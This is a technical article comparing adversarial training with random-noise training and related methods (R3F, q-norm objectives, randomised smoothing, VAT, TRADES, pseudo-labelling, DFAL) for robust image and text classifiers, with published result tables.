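In one setting, fine-tuning language models, researchers replaced the adversarial search with random noise without making the results worse. The goal there was to reduce two problems that can arise when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a specific task: results can vary a lot from run to run, and the model can lose general knowledge. Two methods, SMART and FreeLB, address these problems by searching, as adversarial training does, for small harmful changes, in this case to the model's internal representation of the text. FreeLB trains on the changes that most raise the loss, and SMART adds a penalty for the largest change in the model's predictions that it can find within a small ball around the original representation.

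Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the search. Their method, R3F, draws a single random vector $z$, either Gaussian or uniform, and minimises

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+z)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ stands for the model's predicted probabilities and $\mathrm{KL}_S$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. SMART has the same form with the worst $z$ in the ball instead of a random one, so this is close to the controlled replacement that the noise explanation calls for.

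R3F matched or beat the adversarial methods on most tasks in GLUE, a collection of English sentence-classification tests. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the best of ten R3F runs reached 97.0%, compared with published results of 96.9% for SMART and 96.7% for FreeLB. R3F also needed less computation than either adversarial method. Each update takes the equivalent of 4 forward passes through the model with R3F, at least 6 with SMART or FreeLB, and 3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned models and trained a simple classifier on their representations for other tasks. R3F, or a variant that also limits how steep the final layer can be, did best there too, which suggests that the noise preserved more of what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

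All of these comparisons measure generalisation on ordinary text, for which a penalty on the model's average sensitivity may be enough, as Bishop's theorem would suggest. An attacker looks for the worst case, which the average can hide. R3F's scores therefore don't conflict with the 2014 control, which measured error under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues gave no clean error for the networks trained on noise in that control, so noise might have matched the small gain in clean accuracy that adversarial training brought on MNIST.

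## What happens between random noise and the worst case?

Training on random noise lowers the average loss around each image, while adversarial training lowers the maximum. Other objectives lie between the two and help show which part of adversarial training's benefit comes from concentrating on the worst perturbations.

### From the average loss to the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a family of objectives that connects the two ends. Draw a random perturbation $\delta$ from the ball and let $\ell(\delta)\ge 0$ be the loss on the perturbed image. The *q-norm* of the loss is

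$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the average loss under noise. A higher power gives large losses more influence, and as $q$ grows without limit the q-norm approaches the maximum loss in the ball. (The $q$ here has nothing to do with the norm that measures the size of the perturbation.)

As an example, an image might have only five possible perturbations, all equally likely, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 4.0. Differentiating the q-norm shows that a training update weights each perturbation's gradient in proportion to $\ell^{\,q-1}$, where $\ell$ is that perturbation's loss. This gives the last column below.

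| $q$ | q-norm of the loss | Weight on the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 80% |
| 3 | 2.34 | 98% |
| 10 | 3.41 | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.94 | almost 100% |
| no limit | 4.00 | 100% |

Raising $q$ is therefore a gradual form of hard example mining. With five perturbations, the q-norm at $q=10$ is close to the maximum, but far larger values of $q$ are needed for real images. If the loss is $M$ in a region that fills a share $p$ of the ball and zero elsewhere, the q-norm is $Mp^{1/q}$. On MNIST, a box half as wide as the ball in each of the 784 pixels fills $2^{-784}$, or about $10^{-236}$, of the ball's volume. For a region of that size, the q-norm would be $0.004M$ at $q=100$ and $0.58M$ at $q=1000$.

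Random draws would never land in such a region, so they can't be used to estimate the q-norm for large $q$. Rice and colleagues instead sample from a series of distributions with density proportional to $\ell(\delta)^t$, where $t$ rises from 0 to $q$. The first samples are plain noise, and the later ones cluster where the loss is high. The geometric mean of all the sampled losses estimates the q-norm. Rice and colleagues move the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the loss, so except when $q$ is small, the estimate depends on the same gradient information as an attack.

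They measured networks with ordinary, noise and adversarial training, using a max-norm budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10:

| Data set and training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.420 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, random noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.692 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.270 |
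| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Noise training lowered the loss at every point on the scale, even under attack. But a loss of 7.4 still corresponds to a probability of about 0.0006 for the correct class, so the attack still succeeds. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network has the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and the adversarially trained network has the lowest from $q=100$ on. The adversarially trained network's loss hardly rises before the last column, but it starts higher than the ordinary network's. It does worse on typical noise in exchange for doing much better in rare directions.

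### Leaving out a small share of perturbations

The parameter $q$ is hard to interpret, since nobody knows in advance what $q=100$ protects against. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a parameter with a plainer meaning, the small share $\rho$ of perturbations to leave out. It defines the loss of an image as the smallest number $u$ such that at most a share $\rho$ of the perturbations give a loss above $u$. In the example with five losses, $\rho=0.2$ leaves out the 4.0 and gives $u=0.4$.

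This quantity is difficult to minimise directly, so they minimise an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, which is called conditional value at risk in finance. For each image the algorithm draws random perturbations, adjusts a threshold until about a share $\rho$ of the losses lies above it, and updates the weights using only those perturbations. With $\rho=1$ this is ordinary noise training, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches training on the maximum loss. The bound can be loose. In the example it is 4.0 at $\rho=0.2$, ten times the quantity it bounds, because it averages the losses that the quantity's definition leaves out.

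With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on random noise | Accuracy under PGD | Images right for at least 99% of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

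Probabilistically robust learning keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and does best on the measure in the last column, which it was designed to improve. It gives no protection against PGD here. Robey and colleagues also varied $\rho$ and found that smaller values raised adversarial accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, as expected, since a smaller $\rho$ moves the objective towards the maximum.

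They present the small loss of clean accuracy as an advantage over adversarial training, and prove a version of this claim for linear classifiers that separate two Gaussian classes when perturbations are bounded in Euclidean norm. For any fixed $0<\rho\le 1/2$, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best clean error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, but the gap doesn't shrink when $\rho=0$.

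In high dimensions, random perturbations barely move an image towards a flat boundary, so resisting 99% of them is a weak requirement. For $d=3072$, 99% of the perturbations drawn from a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ move the image less than $0.042\varepsilon$ in that direction. A classifier could therefore meet the requirement with a boundary only $0.05\varepsilon$ away, which any attacker would find. Even with $\rho$ at one in a million, a distance of about $0.09\varepsilon$ would be enough. Resisting most random perturbations may be sufficient for a camera with a noisy sensor, but not for a filter that people are trying to get past.

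### Sampling from an adversarial distribution

Random draws are a poor way to reach the far end of the scale. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) sample with the help of the gradient instead. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they aim to draw altered images $x'$ from the distribution

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x')\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(-c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(c_2L(\theta,x',y)\big).$$

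The first factor gives more weight to images close to $x$, and the second to images with high loss. If $c_2$ is zero, only Gaussian noise is left. The sampler starts from a completely random image and takes 100 steps, each of which adds a little noise and then follows the gradient towards a smaller distance from $x$ and a higher loss. In practice, this is much closer to an ordinary attack than to the exact sampling their theory assumes. Exact Langevin sampling, on which they base the procedure, would need noise of about 0.77 per step at their step size of 0.3, but they used 0.001.

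Unusually, the weighting gives *less* weight to harder examples. In the theoretical version, each sample's weight is proportional to $\exp(-c_2L)$, which cancels the factor that favoured high loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training gradient converges to that of plain Gaussian noise training as the number of samples per image grows, so the method, taken literally, would be an indirect way of injecting noise.

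The version they ran, however, uses one altered image for each clean image and compares the weights across a batch of 256 different images. With $c_2=0.42$, the hardest images in the batch would then get almost no weight, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with $\beta=0.001$. At that value, two examples whose losses differ by 10 have weights that differ by 1%. Their appendix shows that $\beta=0$ would give unweighted adversarial training on the same samples, so the method as run is very close to the adversarial end of the range.

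They tested the networks with random perturbations far larger than the usual attack budget. For ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, budget 8/255 | Chance of resisting random perturbations of scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| Their samples, unweighted | 83.0% | 32.2% | 79.8% |
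| Probabilistic Adversarial Training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the improvement on random perturbations came from training on adversarial examples of any kind. Compared with standard adversarial training, the new method gained 3.6 points on random perturbations but lost 13 points under PGD. The weights have a small effect in this table. They appeared to add three points in one CIFAR-100 comparison, while in another they added nothing. Weights this close to equal should hardly matter, so variation between training runs may explain part of the difference.

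### Voting over noise at test time

In one method, noise does give a guarantee against the worst case. *Randomised smoothing* takes any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and builds a second classifier $g$ from it. To classify an image, $g$ shows $f$ many copies with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

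$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer of $g$. With two classes this becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma=0.5$ and 99% of the noisy copies get the same answer, the certified radius is 1.16.

Their proof finds the base classifier that is easiest to attack among all those that return the top class with probability $p_A$. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and an attack of length $R$ brings its vote to exactly half and half. The calculation is the same as in the half-space formula of Ford and colleagues. They assumed that the network's boundary was flat, whereas here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the result holds for every $f$. The bound is also tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

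The guarantee covers $g$ but not $f$. Suppose that $f$ gives the wrong answer in a tiny region at distance 0.01 from the image. Almost no noisy copies land in that region, so the vote and the certified radius are almost unchanged, but an attacker who faces $f$ directly needs a perturbation of length only 0.01. To change the answer of $g$, a small perturbation has to change the answers of $f$ on a large share of the noisy copies. Linear classifiers are an exception, because smoothing leaves their answers unchanged and the formula gives the true distance to the boundary, so the guarantee also holds for $f$.

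The method still needs noise training, because the vote is useful only if $f$ can recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that one established method certified 55.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 0.5 when the base classifier had trained on noise, and 10.6%, about what guessing would give, when it had not. Noise training produces high accuracy on noisy images, as it did in the experiments of Ford and colleagues, and the vote turns that accuracy into resistance to attacks.

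Certifying the vote takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to estimate $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, the certified radius is just under $4\sigma$. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a *certified accuracy* of 49%, the share of images that it both classified correctly and certified at that radius.

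### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

If noise training were the best preparation for the vote, an adversarial search would add nothing to it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, tested this by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. They looked for the nearby image that most lowers the average probability of the correct class over the noise:

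$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[F_y(x'+\delta)\big],$$

where $F_y$ is the base network's probability for class $y$. They estimated the average from between one and eight noise samples, and then trained the base network on noisy copies of $\hat x$ instead of noisy copies of $x$. Certification worked as before, so the guarantee doesn't rely on the training attack being a strong one.

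| Certified Euclidean radius, CIFAR-10 | Noise training | Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The search for adversarial examples has to target the classifier that people will use, which here is the vote. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network prepares it for single worst points instead, so it gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than this method.

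A Euclidean radius of 1.75 covers every CIFAR-10 perturbation of up to 8/255 per value, the usual max-norm budget. At that radius, Salman and colleagues certified 24% of the images, compared with 10% after noise training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 45.8% of images correctly under the max-norm budget, but this means only that the attacks they tried failed on those images.

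Recent work has moved much of the noise handling out of the classifier. *Diffusion-denoised smoothing* removes the noise from each copy with a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to predict noise, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which tries to avoid using one noise level for all images, also builds on this method and attributes state-of-the-art results to diffusion denoisers. But the denoiser's noise estimates are partly wrong, so its outputs differ from real images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that causes the most damage after denoising and trained the classifier on the results. This significantly raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for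 Fast Certified Robustness* makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network.

### Can one mine hard examples from random noise?

The hard-example explanation predicts that keeping the worst of many random draws should recover some of the benefit of adversarial training. Rice and colleagues came close to testing this on MNIST. At $q=1000$, the q-norm over a set of random draws is almost equal to the largest loss among them, and nearly all of the training weight falls on that draw. They trained one network this way with 50 draws per image, and another at the same $q$ with their gradient-guided samples. These are the losses under PGD:

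| Training on MNIST | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|
| Random draws, $q=1$ | 7.36 |
| Random draws, $q=1000$ | 3.49 |
| Gradient-guided samples, $q=1000$ | 1.65 |
| PGD | 0.27 |

Selection alone halved the loss, so the prediction holds. But a loss of 3.49 still corresponds to a probability of only 3% for the correct class, compared with 76% after PGD training. Robey and colleagues, whose algorithm also selects the hardest random draws, got similar results. Their method reached 26% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 5% for plain noise training and 94% for adversarial training, but brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.

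More draws would help, but very slowly. An attack shifts the linear score with 784 equal weights 28 times as far as a typical draw of $\pm\varepsilon$ noise. The worst of 50 draws shifts it about 8% as far as the attack does, the worst of 2,000 about 12%, and the worst of a million about 17%. The gap also appears in real networks, such as the ordinarily trained MNIST network, where the largest loss among 2,000 random draws averaged about 0.27, while 100 steps of PGD found a loss of 11.6.

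Adversarial training resembles hard-negative mining in that both concentrate on high-loss inputs. This does improve robustness, and it still helps when the final classifier votes over noisy copies of the input. But mining selects from existing examples, and the examples that matter most here are so rare that no practical number of random perturbations would include one, so the attack has to construct them from the gradient.

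## In what sense does the model request labels?

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to active learning because in both, the current model determines which points it trains on next. That part of the comparison holds up well. The idea that the model requests labels is harder to defend, because the labeller just copies the original example's label, which the learner already has. Copying the label does add the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, and this assumption is useful even for images that nobody has labelled.

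### The two loops side by side

The table compares an active learner that constructs its own queries with adversarial training.

| Step | Active learning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a point | The learner uses the current model to construct an input whose class is in doubt | The attack uses the current model and the label $y$ to find an input near $x$ with high loss |
| Obtain a label | Somebody looks at the new input and names its class | The procedure attaches $y$, and nobody looks |
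| Update | The learner adds the new pair to its training set and retrains | The procedure takes one gradient step and discards the altered image |

Both loops choose points based on the current weights, and they tend to pick ones close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it.

An active learner picks a point because its label is unknown, and the labeller's answer may contradict what the learner has learned so far. In adversarial training, the label is known before the adversarial example is generated and is copied from the clean image. Anyone with the clean images, their labels and the training code could reproduce every adversarial example and its label without consulting a labeller. A run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 generates five million adversarial examples, but all their labels come from the original 50,000.

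The copied labels therefore contain no new observations. They do contain an assumption. If $c(x)$ is the true class of an input, then copying its label amounts to assuming that

$$c(x')=c(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Whoever sets the perturbation budget assumes that each training example's label holds for every point in the ball of allowed perturbations around it. This is a strong assumption, and it is only as reliable as that person's knowledge of the task.

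Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with one example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. An ordinary classifier could put its boundary at 0.05 and still fit both examples. With a budget of 0.3, the copied labels place everything up to 0.3 in class A and everything from 0.7 in class B, which rules that boundary out. More adversarial examples would not help to decide where between 0.3 and 0.7 the boundary should go, whereas a true labeller could still give useful answers there.

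The assumption doesn't depend on an image's class, so training can impose it on unlabelled images. If the assumption accounts for most of the robustness, adversarial training should still produce robust networks when most of the labels are missing.

### Replacing the label with the model's own prediction

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, took the label out of the attack. Their method, virtual adversarial training or VAT, uses the network's current prediction in its place. As they set it out in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), the attack looks for

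$$r_{\text{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x,\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x+r,\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $p$ stands for the predicted class probabilities, $\hat\theta$ for the current weights and KL for the difference between two sets of probabilities. Training then adds this difference, averaged over all images, to the ordinary loss on the labelled ones. If the network gives an unlabelled photograph a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, VAT finds the nearby image where that prediction changes most and trains the network to answer 70 to 30 there too. The photograph may in fact show a fox. With the true label in place of the first $p$, the formula becomes ordinary adversarial training.

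The difference has its minimum, zero, at $r=0$, so its gradient there is also zero and a single FGSM-style step would have no direction to follow. VAT instead takes a tiny random step, computes the gradient at the new point and rescales it to length $\varepsilon$. This approximates the direction in which the difference curves upwards most steeply. Repeating the calculation brought no noticeable improvement.

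On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues obtained these errors on clean test images:

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations, own prediction as target | 0.84% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget, true label as target | 0.71% |
| VAT | 0.64% |

Replacing the true label at the perturbed point with the network's own prediction did no harm, and may have helped slightly. VAT also beat random perturbations when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and more unlabelled ones, its error was 14.9%, against 18.6% for random perturbations. On MNIST, random perturbations still did worse when nine were averaged per update to make the updates about as steady as VAT's. In the language-model experiments with R3F, by contrast, random noise did as well as searching for a perturbation.

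These results mostly concern clean accuracy, and the method's robustness tests used only its own kind of perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, applied a similar idea to robust accuracy. They start from the identity

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error},$$

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the clean error is 12.7% and the boundary error 41.5%. More than three quarters of the robust error therefore comes from images that the network classifies correctly until someone perturbs them.

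Their method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, and $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the robustness term. The label appears only in the accuracy term. The robustness term compares the network's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image, whatever the image shows. On CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 0.031, about 8/255, 20 steps of PGD gave these results:

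| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on random noise | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, copied labels | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda=1$ | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, $1/\lambda=6$ | 84.9% | 56.6% |

Part of TRADES's advantage over adversarial training comes from other differences between the training runs. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained their own adversarial baseline on a network as deep as the one used for TRADES. In their tests, the baseline reached 52.9% accuracy under attack and TRADES 57.1%. Under a stronger attack, the figures were 47.1% and 52.6%. TRADES was still about five points ahead, although it doesn't copy labels to the perturbed points.

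TRADES is only a weak test of doing without labels, because its accuracy term uses the true label of every training image. As the network learns to predict those labels, its prediction on a clean image approaches the label that ordinary adversarial training would have copied to the perturbed image. A harder test would use images that have no labels.

### How many labels does robustness need?

Robust accuracy seems to require more data than clean accuracy. Uesato and colleagues point out that, under attack, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified nearly all its training images correctly but fewer than half of the test images. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust accuracy requires more data in a simple statistical model. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato's group independently asked whether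 the extra data need labels.

In the model, each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $x=y\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is a fixed vector with $d$ coordinates and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The classifier returns the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ training examples. For simplicity, let every coordinate of $\mu$ be 1. Each coordinate of $\theta$ is then 1 plus an error of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

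The errors in different coordinates largely cancel on clean inputs but add up under a max-norm attack, because the attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which grows with the magnitude of every coordinate of $\theta$. With a million coordinates, $\sigma=56$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, ten labelled examples are enough for about 84% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stays below 50% until there are about 190.

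Carmon and colleagues fill the gap with *self-training*. They use the classifier from the few labelled examples to guess the labels of $m$ unlabelled inputs, and then average again with the guesses $\tilde y_i$, known as pseudo-labels:

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\tilde y_iy_i\Big)\mu+\frac1m\sum_i\tilde y_i\,\xi_i .$$

A wrong guess subtracts $\mu$ instead of adding it. In the example, 16% of the guesses are wrong, so the first term is $0.68\mu$, which is shorter than $\mu$ but points the same way. The noise term shrinks as $m$ grows. In the example, reaching the same precision takes roughly twice as many unlabelled inputs as labelled ones.

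Carmon and colleagues proved a general version. They choose $\sigma$ so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a clean error of at most a third. When the dimension is large enough, the robust error falls to 0.1% with either $4n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labelled examples or $n_0$ labelled examples and $288n_0\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled ones. The proof uses 72 times as many inputs when they are unlabelled, but this factor doesn't grow with the dimension, while the saving in labels does. In a version with less noise, Uesato and colleagues needed only one label, because the unlabelled inputs form two clouds and a single label shows which cloud belongs to which class.

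Real images don't follow the two-Gaussian model, but unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels needed in other settings too. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, studied guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution of the data. They proved that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can need arbitrarily fewer labels than earlier methods did. Unlabelled data gives no such reduction in ordinary learning.

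### Photographs without labels

Both groups also tested the idea on real images. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated up to 32,000 others as unlabelled. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 4,000, used it to assign pseudo-labels to the rest, and ran adversarial training on all the images. Their best version included a term like VAT's, with PGD as the attack. For comparison, they trained a network on the same images with all the true labels restored. They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues ran a larger SVHN experiment with about 73,000 labelled images and 531,000 whose labels they removed.

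The table gives robust accuracy. The budgets differ between the rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Data set and labels kept | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With true labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 73,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The images without their labels produced 94%, 91% and 96% of the gain that they produced with them. (Uesato and colleagues give figures close to 98% for their two experiments, but these seem to be ratios of the final accuracies.)

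CIFAR-10 also has a large outside source of images, because it is a hand-labelled subset of *80 Million Tiny Images*, a collection of small pictures from search engines. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to pick 500,000 more pictures from this collection that seemed to belong to the ten classes. They pseudo-labelled these pictures and trained on them together with the original 50,000 images, using a loss much like that of TRADES. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 55.4% for TRADES to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%.

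A network trained on the same images and pseudo-labels in the ordinary way, without perturbations, reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. So extra images and labels give no robustness unless the training also requires the same answer throughout each ball.

The gain from Tiny Images depends on the attack. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 of these images and, with a network of the same depth, gained five points over TRADES under 20-step PGD but only 0.8 points under their stronger attack. With a much deeper network, the gain under the stronger attack was 3.7 points, but some of that may be due to the depth.

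Uesato and colleagues then replaced randomly chosen pseudo-labels with wrong classes. Robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. With half of them wrong, it had fallen by less than ten points and was still eight points above the best result without unlabelled images. They got a similar result with more realistic mistakes, made by classifiers trained on too few images. In ordinary training, mistakes of this kind reduced clean accuracy almost one for one.

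One explanation is that the unlabelled images mainly teach the network to give stable answers. A picture of a deer with the pseudo-label "frog" teaches the network the wrong class, but it still trains the network to give the same answer throughout the ball of small perturbations around that picture.

### Is a pseudo-label still a label?

One can object that these experiments still had a labeller. A classifier trained on true labels produced the pseudo-labels, and the one that Carmon and colleagues used was right on 96% of CIFAR-10 test images.

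Carmon and colleagues have evidence that this matters. They trained another network on the same 500,000 pictures but used its own changing predictions as targets, as in VAT:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra pictures | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Extra pictures, own predictions as targets | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Extra pictures, fixed pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% |

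Only about one of the seven points was gained without fixed pseudo-labels. A suggested explanation is that the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to be a good signal in themselves, whereas a network in robust training never becomes accurate enough on clean images to supply equally good targets. The network's own predictions did better when labels were scarce, accounting for about 13 of the 22 points gained in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels.

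So a good guess at the class of each clean picture does help. But this doesn't support the idea of requesting labels at adversarial points, because in every version of these experiments the perturbed picture takes its target from the clean one. The pseudo-labels aren't new observations either, since a computer derived them from the existing labels and the pictures.

The pictures themselves are new observations, because they show where real images lie. Stability around relevant pictures helps more than stability around random ones. When Carmon and colleagues replaced their selection with 500,000 random Tiny Images, few of which showed any of the ten classes, the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training was negligible. When about 80% of the pictures were relevant, the gain was close to the full one. Uesato and colleagues reached 54.1% robust accuracy with 32,000 unlabelled images from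 CIFAR-10 itself, and 48.6% with the same number from Tiny Images.

Adversarial examples can't supply this kind of information, because they stay within the balls around images that the learner already has. The experiments with unlabelled data therefore show that assuming a constant label within each ball helps more when the assumption can be applied in more of the places where test images will fall. They don't show that an adversarial example is as informative as a new photograph.

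### Letting the attack choose what people label

An attack can also serve real active learning, in which people supply the labels. Ducoffe and Precioso (2018), in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*, wanted to ask about images near the decision boundary, where a label should change the model most. Active learners often look for such images by checking where the network is least confident, but adversarial examples show that a network can be very confident and wrong. Ducoffe and Precioso measured the distance to the boundary with an attack instead. Each round of their method, DFAL, works like this:

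1. Train the network on the images labelled so far.
2. Draw a random pool of unlabelled images and attack each one with DeepFool, which treats the classifier as locally linear, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes.
3. Ask people to label the images that needed the smallest perturbation.
4. Add each of these images to the training set, together with its perturbed copy under the same label.

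DeepFool works on images that nobody has labelled yet. The perturbed copy needs no separate label, because the label a person gives the original image applies to both training examples.

They compared DFAL with several other ways of choosing images, including *core-set* selection, which picks images that cover the whole collection as evenly as possible. The data were MNIST, pictures of shoes and bags, and doodles from Google's Quick-Draw, and the networks were LeNet5 and the larger VGG8. This is how many human labels each method needed to come within half a point of the accuracy that the full training set gives:

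| Data set and network | DFAL | Core-set | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet5 | 1,210 | 1,810 | 60,000 |
| MNIST, VGG8 | 980 | 1,270 | 60,000 |
| Shoes and bags, LeNet5 | 1,070 | 860 | 184,792 |
| Shoes and bags, VGG8 | 530 | 400 | 184,792 |
| Quick-Draw, LeNet5 | 7,470 | at least 8,590 | 444,971 |
| Quick-Draw, VGG8 | 4,810 | at least 6,750 | 444,971 |

The last column makes the savings look larger than they are, because these data sets contain far more images than the task needs. On MNIST, LeNet5 reached 95.3% accuracy with 1,000 randomly chosen labels, compared with 98.0% for both DFAL and core-set selection. DFAL did better than core-set selection on MNIST and Quick-Draw, but worse on shoes and bags.

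It isn't clear how much of DFAL's success comes from its choice of images, because its networks also trained on the perturbed copies and so had about twice as many examples per label as the core-set networks. One experiment suggests that the choice matters. Ducoffe and Precioso used LeNet5 to choose 1,000 MNIST images, then trained VGG8 on them. VGG8 reached 97.8% accuracy, compared with 96.9% for images chosen by core-set selection and 94.5% for random images. But when they used VGG8 to choose Quick-Draw images for LeNet5, accuracy was no better than with random images. All these figures are accuracies on clean images, so they don't measure robustness.

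*Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) uses a related approach to help choose which sentences people should label. It applies VAT's perturbation, which also needs no label, to measure how sharply a model's prediction changes around each sentence.

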